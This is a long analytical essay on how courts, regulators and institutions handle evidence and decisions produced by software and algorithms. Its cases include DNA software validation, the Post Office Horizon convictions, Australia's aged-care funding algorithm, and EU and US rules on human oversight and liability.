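An American laboratory must run its own validation study of probabilistic genotyping software before using it on cases. The study should show which kinds of sample the software handles well with that laboratory's equipment and staff. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated.

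In 2020, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these studies. Complying with it can help the prosecution. The judge in *U.S. v. Anderson* counted the software's compliance with ASB 018 and other standards in favour of admitting its results.

Jin and colleagues examined how reliable that assurance is. They listed every requirement in ASB 018 that uses the word "shall" and compared the list with five validation reports. The reports ran to more than 280 pages and covered different versions of STRmix at laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. When the researchers read vague wording as leniently as possible, all five reports complied. They then compared the reports with the standard's apparent aims, which they drew from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found that the testing often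 fell well short.

| What ASB 018 asks for | What laboratories did | What this left unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Address accuracy | All five tested accuracy only on samples from one person | Accuracy on simple two-person mixtures, which the standard also considers suitable for the test |
| Evaluate the settings that users enter | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors when measuring errors | How often it errs when an analyst miscounts |
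| Address precision, or whether repeated runs agree | Maryland used a single four-person mixture | Whether runs agree on other mixtures |

Analysts often miscount the contributors to a DNA mixture. In New York's second study, they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software gave several false negatives on such samples, failing to link people to mixtures that contained their DNA. A laboratory could still comply by measuring error rates with the correct number, then changing the number separately to see whether the ratios rise or fall, but it would never find out how often a miscount leads to a wrong result.

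The New York report also claimed that a trained analyst would notice when some of the software's intermediate results looked odd and correct the problem. The laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this. Boeing had made a similar assumption about pilots and MCAS.

In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not said beforehand what rates it would accept, so hardly any result could have counted as a failure. None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. Without limits set by the laboratory, the defence can't argue that a sample falls outside them, which makes a challenge like the one in *Ortiz* much harder.

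These findings show only that the reports are weak evidence that STRmix is reliable in a particular laboratory, not that STRmix is unreliable. Five reports is also a small sample, given that 91 American laboratories use STRmix. Three of the five were written before ASB 018 existed, and only Maryland's included a claim of compliance with it. An accreditation body might read the standard more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. Two of the researchers, including Adams, often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. Still, anyone can check the findings against the five reports, which are all public.

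Most laboratories' reports are not public. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft review of the science of DNA mixtures, which it finalised in 2024. The draft concluded that too little public data existed for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods of analysing mixtures are, including those that use software. If a laboratory published its test data, a defendant's expert could look for results from samples like the one in the case without needing the software's source code.

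### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, and the Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had pressed for the change. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), this presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

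There is a practical case for the presumption. Courts deal with huge numbers of driving offences that involve computer evidence, and a trial about each device would overwhelm them. The Law Commission also thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data.

Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had errors. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches and were liable for missing money, found that the system showed shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's records.

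Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon was at fault. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records that might have proved it, without success. A jury convicted her of theft and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

Misra needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but that evidence was held by the Post Office, which was prosecuting her, and Fujitsu, which had supplied the system. The Post Office also told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems, so each complaint looked like one person's excuse. Someone who had seen all the complaints together would have had good reason to suspect the software, just as a hospital can find a flaw in a protocol by collecting its staff's overrides.

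The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had also failed in its duty as prosecutor to disclose evidence that might help the defence. A prosecutor who hides known faults might also mislead a court that asked for proof of reliability. But without the presumption, the Post Office would at least have had to produce evidence about Horizon in every contested case, even if the defendant had not found a fault.

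In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the law. The Ministry of Justice said in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. The ministry would exclude evidence that a device merely records, and it gave as examples text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from phones.

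That boundary is hard to defend. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, points out that phone extraction reports depend on the accuracy of the software that produces them. A breathalyser also calculates its reading. The ministry may have based the distinction more on how many cases courts can handle than on which devices can go wrong.

Members of the House of Lords have since tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) describes a February amendment that would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Parallel Parliament also records a March redraft, which would have abolished the presumption and required courts to make rules for challenging computer evidence. Peers from several parties supported the redraft.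 The government appeared to prefer changing only the Criminal Procedure Rules, which one speaker complained would leave the presumption in place.

In the same debate, as Parallel Parliament records, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a software fault could make a case without access to the system that produced the evidence. Even if the presumption were abolished, defendants would still need information to test the prosecution's claims. Courts could order prosecutors to hand over a system's error logs and change records at the start of a contested case. That would be much cheaper than an expert review of every computer, and it would have helped Misra more than a theoretical right to rebut the presumption.

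The argument also concerns current cases. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the first conviction based on Capture, a program the Post Office used before Horizon, was going to the Court of Appeal, and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party offering expert testimony to show that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers DNA software when an expert witness presents the results, which is usually the case. Its reach is less clear when no expert is involved. For example, a police officer might run a facial-recognition search and report the result without knowing how the software works. In Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer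 from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold "machine-generated" evidence to the standards of Rule 702 even if no expert presented it. The original wording, reproduced in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempted "basic scientific instruments". Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no need for a rule yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts.

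The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that it had rewritten the proposal but would not seek more comments on it until it had heard from technical specialists. The new draft applies only to artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side before trial.

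A note attached to the draft lists factors for judges to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to it. These cover much of what the defence wanted in *Pickett*, though the note doesn't mention source code. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence, but could still admit it if an expert presents studies showing a low error rate. This exception partly accepts Cybergenetics' argument that good tests can make up for secrecy or complexity. Judges would then have to examine those tests closely, and Jin and colleagues' findings suggest that a certificate of compliance isn't enough.

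The committee also worries that nobody can cross-examine a program. An opponent can ask a human expert what would change her mind, or why she ignored a piece of evidence. The nearest equivalent with software is to rerun it with different inputs, which requires access to the system.

Rule 707 now seems unlikely to take effect soon, if ever. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee overseeing the process declined to act on it in June 2026. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. The specialists met the advisory committee on 15 October and had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*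 (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

AI has no obvious definition. The revised draft defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A simple spreadsheet that forecasts sales might therefore count as AI, but Horizon probably would not because it only kept accounts.

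## What happens when professionals lose the power to override?

Since 1 November 2025, Australian home care assessors who interview older people about the help they need have had to accept the level of ongoing support that the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) produces, even when they think it is plainly wrong. Unlike Seema Misra, who couldn't get the records she needed to dispute Horizon's accounts, an assessor who disagrees with the tool has usually collected the evidence herself, but she has no authority to act on it.

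The money comes from Support at Home, a government program that subsidises services such as cleaning, gardening and preparing food so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the program has eight levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. A result one level too low costs a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

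### How the tool sets a funding level

The assessor asks about the person's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and enters the answers. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can complete home support assessments and clinical assessors can complete comprehensive ones. The IAT also contains 11 validated clinical tools, such as tests of memory or mobility, which assessors use when a person's condition makes them necessary.

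Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the algorithm that turns these answers into a funding level:

1. It rates the person's functional abilities.
2. It takes account of how well the person's existing help meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and similar help.

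The second layer would distinguish between two women who both struggle to shower if one has a daughter who helps her every morning. The third layer consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight. A separate algorithm rates how urgently a person needs help, which determines how long she waits.

An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the funding decision, but neither the delegate nor the assessor can override the algorithm's result.

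### How the override disappeared

The department tested the IAT's questions in a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultants Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry did not review the model, and said it was outside their scope to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it determined anyone's funding. They also found gaps in the data. For example, assessors rarely used the cognitive tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, in the first half of the trial.

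According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors apparently didn't know about it. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that they had expected to be able to override the algorithm's results using their clinical judgement, and that the government removed this power without public consultation when Support at Home began.

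The released papers show that the department issued a new assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the program started, and prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors. Officials described the change as a clarification.

| What the assessor wants to recommend | Can she override the algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Short-term restorative care | Yes |
| End-of-life care at home | Yes |
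| Transition care | Yes |
| Residential care | Yes, unless she also recommends ongoing home support |
| A different level of ongoing home support | No |

The department told staff that this followed from the Aged Care Rules 2025, which set out the criteria for each level and do not allow a different one.

This is machine priority, as in airliners' collision-avoidance systems, but with different exceptions. A pilot may disobey a dangerous instruction. The Australian exceptions let an assessor choose another type of care, but none covers a case in which the algorithm has set the wrong level. Aviation's main reason for machine priority, lack of time, also doesn't apply to home care, where an assessor can ask a colleague for a second opinion.

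The rules provide for mistakes in the data. A delegate can request a correction within 42 days of a decision, and the older person can ask for a review within 28 days of receiving notice of it. But in a broken-leg case, where every answer is accurate but the algorithm leaves out something decisive, a correction doesn't help and the assessor can't do anything about it.

### The case for consistency

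The department argues that the algorithm gives people with similar needs the same funding, and that assessors still use their clinical judgement when they complete the assessment. The department has good reason to worry about consistency. Manchanda and colleagues' study of bail in Texas showed how often two officials can disagree about similar cases. Australia's assessors work for many organisations, which share contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Without a common rule, a person's funding might depend on which organisation assessed her.

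Public money is also limited. Federal probation officers in the United States changed about 10% of risk levels, nearly always upward, and assessors who have just met a frail person might do the same. Raising 10% of people by one level would cost an extra A$530,000 to A$2 million a year for every 1,000 assessments. Under a fixed budget, that money would have to come from other people's care. But the budget may not have been the immediate constraint. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports an MP's figure of A$1.4 billion in unspent funds last financial year. The minister blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity.

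Equal treatment also depends on assessors recording the same facts in the same way. Two assessors can hear the same account of a fall and record it differently, and the algorithm will then give different results. An assessor who expects the result to be too low may also be tempted to exaggerate the person's frailty. An override leaves a record because the system prompts the assessor for a reason, but an exaggerated answer looks like any other. Exaggeration would also corrupt the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

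Meehl's evidence that formulas predict better than experts supports the department less than it might seem to. Those studies compared predictions with outcomes, such as whether a student passed. According to Hindustan Times, the best way to build a tool like the IAT is to find out what care people at each level of need received and whether it worked. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used the answers to the assessment to estimate how much support a person would need. A formula built from such estimates can be more consistent than the experts, but nobody can show that it is more accurate without an independent measure of what people needed.

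The same article argues that each of the 11 clinical tools has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tools are combined. But errors in different tests can also cancel out. The concern that the algorithm may systematically give less than experts would is more serious, because a bias in one direction doesn't cancel out.

### What people complained about

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment while the Ombudsman was still investigating. Lynda Henderson, who was in the working group that helped design the IAT, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called for scrutiny of the algorithm itself on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, which gets steadily worse.

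SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint to the Ombudsman. Their mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An assessor who knows the disease could predict that she would need much more help by the end of that time. The complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but overrides exist for cases like this.

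In July 2026, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) went further, arguing that features of the program too often hasten people's decline and push them into hospital or residential care. These features included the IAT, co-payments and rising prices, so the submission can't show how much of the harm the algorithm caused.

In one set of outcomes reported by Aged Care Guide, reviewers varied or set aside 132 of 224 decisions (59%) and affirmed the other 92. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. We can't infer from these figures how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good reason, and a reviewer may have corrected an assessor's entry rather than the algorithm.

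### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in a report published on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he considered many of the outcomes inappropriate. However, EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that his investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people got a wrong one.

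The Ombudsman's criticisms concern how the department built, explained and supervised the system. The department had cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had therefore tested the questions, but not a system in which the answers determine a person's funding and nobody can intervene.

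According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the Ombudsman also found that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. This weakens the department's argument that clinical judgement is still part of the assessment. But it also complicates the case for letting assessors override the algorithm, since unqualified assessors shouldn't have that power.

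The Ombudsman said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. Both can be right, because regression equations are easy to check for anyone who has them, but the Aged Care Rules set out only the first two layers and left out the equations in the third. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

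### The shadow of Robodebt

According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments. The commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and tell people how to seek a review. It also wanted the government to assign a body to monitor and audit these decisions.

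The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) explains how Robodebt averaged people's incomes when it lacked better information. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would treat her as having earned that much while she was unemployed and send her a debt notice. The agency knew averaging was likely to overstate debts, and had previously used it only as a last resort.

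Critics often call the IAT "robo aged care", a comparison with Robodebt that is only partly fair. Robodebt attributed income to people who had not earned it, while the IAT uses answers from an interview. Robodebt also lacked a legal basis, whereas the government wrote the algorithm's priority into the aged care rules. The Ombudsman wants Parliament to change those rules.

A lesser-known case lies between the two. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) reported on software that cancelled unemployed people's payments. By law, officials were supposed to decide whether cancellation was justified, even after finding that a person had no reasonable excuse for missing an obligation. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the software left out this step. Officials therefore could not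 use the discretion the law gave them.

### The government's response and the Senate

The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

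UA.News dates the government's announcement of the new route to July, but SocialMag dates it to 16 October. They may be describing different measures, the escalation process and the later review route.

Whether this is enough depends on how rare the exceptions are. A central team could apply one standard and notice patterns, which individual assessors cannot do. But if exceptions are common, a queue will build up, and a person whose condition is getting worse will wait longer than if the assessor could override at the interview.

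In November 2026, a Senate committee sided with the Ombudsman in its interim report. According to Head Topics, the committee made 19 recommendations and urged the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms at the point of assessment. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee also blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore the override.

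Parliament could get better evidence while it decides. Assessors could record the level they would have chosen, without changing the result. The department could then follow up the people for whom the assessor's level differed from the algorithm's, and see which of them ran short of help or ended up in hospital.

### When a target replaces a rule

Employers can take away discretion without writing a rule. In the United States, naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is about five. Even if the target applied to an average, an employee who allowed one patient an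 extra day would have to cut a day from another patient's stay.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that staff who departed from the tool's predictions risked discipline. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

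Both accounts could be partly true. A prediction can be advisory in the company's written policy and still control what staff do if their jobs depend on matching it. To find out, a court would need to see how managers set and enforced the targets, and how often staff departed from them.

The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal denials, and that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so, as in Australia, the success rate of appeals can't be taken as the algorithm's error rate.

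In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let the families go ahead with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients and its duty of good faith. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

### Screeners who kept their discretion

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, left more of the decision to its staff. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculates from county records. The model predicts events over the next two years, such as whether a court will remove the child from home. A very high score makes an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor approves an exception.

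After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had caused the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. In their 2020 study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test how far screeners relied on the displayed score. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one on the screen. If screeners had followed the screen blindly, two calls with the same displayed score would have had about the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores were.

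Screeners overrode the tool's scores more often when the scores were wrong, even when doing so required a supervisor's permission. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it altogether.

The screeners could do this partly because they had other evidence. They heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history, including some of the facts the software had miscalculated. Australian assessors also have other evidence, since they meet the person and often see her home. Without the power to override, the assessors could still report an entry that looked wrong, but they couldn't act on a bad result if they didn't know its cause.

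The researchers treated the recalculated score as the correct estimate of risk, though it was still only an estimate. They didn't show that the screeners' decisions left children safer than following the recalculated scores would have. Their result is strongest as a warning about full automation, in which a fault like this would have directly affected decisions about families.

### Who benefits from discretion?

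Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment, which is what most concerns Australia's health department. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail. Release without a cash payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could depart from this by giving a reason.

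Albright found that judges were more likely to depart from the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Part of the racial gap arose because judges in whiter counties changed their practice more after the law took effect. A defendant could therefore be worse off because of where he was arrested, even if each judge treated Black and white defendants the same.

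Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the same law and found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional differences in trends. This doesn't directly contradict Albright's result, because Stevenson looked at who ended up in jail, while Albright looked at judges' initial bail decisions. Stevenson also found that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

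In Allegheny County, discretion had the opposite effect. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared screeners' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 20% under the algorithm and 9% under the screeners. The narrower gap doesn't show whether the county investigated the right families.

If Australia restores the override, it should check who gets one. Families who are confident, speak fluent English and know the system may be better at persuading an assessor that their relative is an exception. The department already requires a reason for each permitted override and monitors how assessment organisations use them. It could extend both practices to funding levels and publish the results by region, language and Indigenous status.

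## Who is responsible in law when expert and algorithm disagree?

An Australian assessor who cannot change a funding level set by an algorithm can hardly be blamed for it. A doctor who can overrule her software is more exposed to liability, because a patient may sue her for following it or for ignoring it. European data-protection law gives rights to people affected by a decision. AI and medical-device regulators set conditions that systems must meet, and courts hearing negligence claims later decide who pays.

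### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the usual example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person put their view to a human and contest the result.

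Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions simply by having an employee approve every result. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Australian delegates who sign funding decisions they can't alter would not meet this standard, although an EU country could still authorise such a system by law if the law included suitable safeguards.

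The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a large credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal properly, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

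After SCHUFA, how far the score determined a decision matters more than who signed it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Most cases will be less clear. The EU Court of Justice set no figure for how often a person must depart from a score, and an override rate alone can't show whether staff really checked.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what explanation a company owes. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it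 must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

Such an explanation would help someone discover that the agency had an old address or another person's debt on file. It would be much less useful for showing that the formula predicts badly, because that takes results from many people. The professional doesn't hold these rights either, so a doctor who disagrees with her hospital's software can't use them to find out how it scored her patient.

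### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the person supervising the system. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

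The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Brandon Mayfield's case showed why the confirmations need to be separate. The FBI colleague who confirmed his fingerprint match already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

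Dennstädt and colleagues told hospitals in June 2026 to prepare for an August 2026 deadline, but the EU postponed it the following month. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those governments use to decide on benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including most AI medical devices. The delay may be useful, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite.

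A hospital that ignores its duties under the Act will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Compensation for injured patients remains mostly a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It will let some patients claim against the maker without proving that anyone was careless.

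### Could the clinician check the recommendation?

In the United States, Congress exempted some clinical software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) medical-device rules in 2016. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. In its current guidance, revised in January 2026, the FDA expects the maker to describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing.

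A prescribing program that displays the relevant guideline and the patient's kidney results could pass this test. Software for urgent decisions generally can't, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis for its recommendation. The 2022 version of the guidance listed stroke and sepsis alarms as examples of software that remains a regulated device. Programs that analyse medical images fail a different condition, so mammography AI needs FDA review even if it explains its output well.

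The test depends on what a clinician could review, even if she never reviews it. Some doctors admit overriding drug alerts without checking them, and people who accept advice may check it just as little. Yet a program that passes the test may reach the ward without the FDA examining it, which leaves the clinician as one of the main safeguards.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an algorithm deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve care automatically. This division is sensible if a wrongful denial does much more harm than a needless approval.

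The law has less effect if the physician just signs what the software proposes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the software was a simple sorting tool for speeding up payment, not AI. Still, a rule about who decides needs some way to check how those decisions are made. SB 1120 partly provides this by letting state regulators inspect insurers' tools.

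A law like California's would probably have done little for the families in the nH Predict lawsuit, because their relatives had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run mainly under federal rules.

### Follow or reject

A patient suing for negligence must normally prove that the clinician fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused an injury. When an algorithm has given its own verdict, there are four possibilities.

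| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician follows it** | The patient gets suitable care and has little to sue over | The patient may be harmed and ask why the clinician didn't check |
| **Clinician rejects it** | The patient may be harmed and ask why the clinician ignored a correct warning | The override prevents harm, and probably nobody hears about it |

The clinician doesn't know whether the software is right when she decides, and the two mistakes she could make leave different evidence. If she rejects a correct warning, the patient's lawyer can point to a record of the software identifying the disease. If she follows a wrong one, the record shows that she and the software agreed, which may look reasonable even if she barely glanced at the scan.

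In England, under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor who makes a mistake isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what she did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a court can reject those doctors' opinion if it doesn't stand up to logical analysis. A radiologist who dismissed an algorithm's correct flag could therefore defend herself by showing that other competent radiologists would have judged the same area harmless, and with good reason.

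NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, confirmed in guidance in September 2026 that these cases still govern claims involving AI, but noted that no court had yet clarified how they apply. It tells clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. It also expects lawyers to ask whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations.

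The standard may shift as the software improves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a transitional period in which using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that once a tool becomes part of standard care, a physician may be liable for ignoring it.

In England, NHS Resolution has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to Daniel Sokol, a barrister and medical ethicist. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites his September 2026 opinion article in the BMJ, "Six rules for doctors using AI". Sokol also reports that the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. The claims are only allegations, and "possible factor" could cover anything from a missed cancer to a badly transcribed consultation.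 None of the claims has yet led to a judgment.

Sokol advises doctors to be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, beyond the fact that the software made it, and to write that reason down. A note that said only "AI reviewed" would be of almost no use to a court. A radiologist might instead write that an area had looked the same for six years, which another radiologist could later check.

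An English hospital doctor rarely pays damages herself, because NHS Resolution's schemes cover care by NHS staff even when they use AI without approval. She is more at risk personally from a complaint to the regulator. NHS Resolution thinks claimants are far more likely to pursue the treating organisation than the software's developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that trusts, which run NHS hospitals, also have a duty of care that they can't delegate.

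The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, wants the law to put more of this burden on developers. In New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, it complains that British law doesn't clearly treat AI systems as products, so clinicians may bear all the liability for a defective one. The society calls this a "liability sink", according to Patient Safety Learning. The society has an obvious interest, but *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports similar advice from medical defence organisations, which say that a fault in the software is no defence for the doctor who used it.

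### What mock jurors think

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have used hypothetical ones. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the American public to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The patient with the bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with cancer died. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that when AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, roughly half sided with the patient in the bleed case and just under two-thirds in the cancer case.

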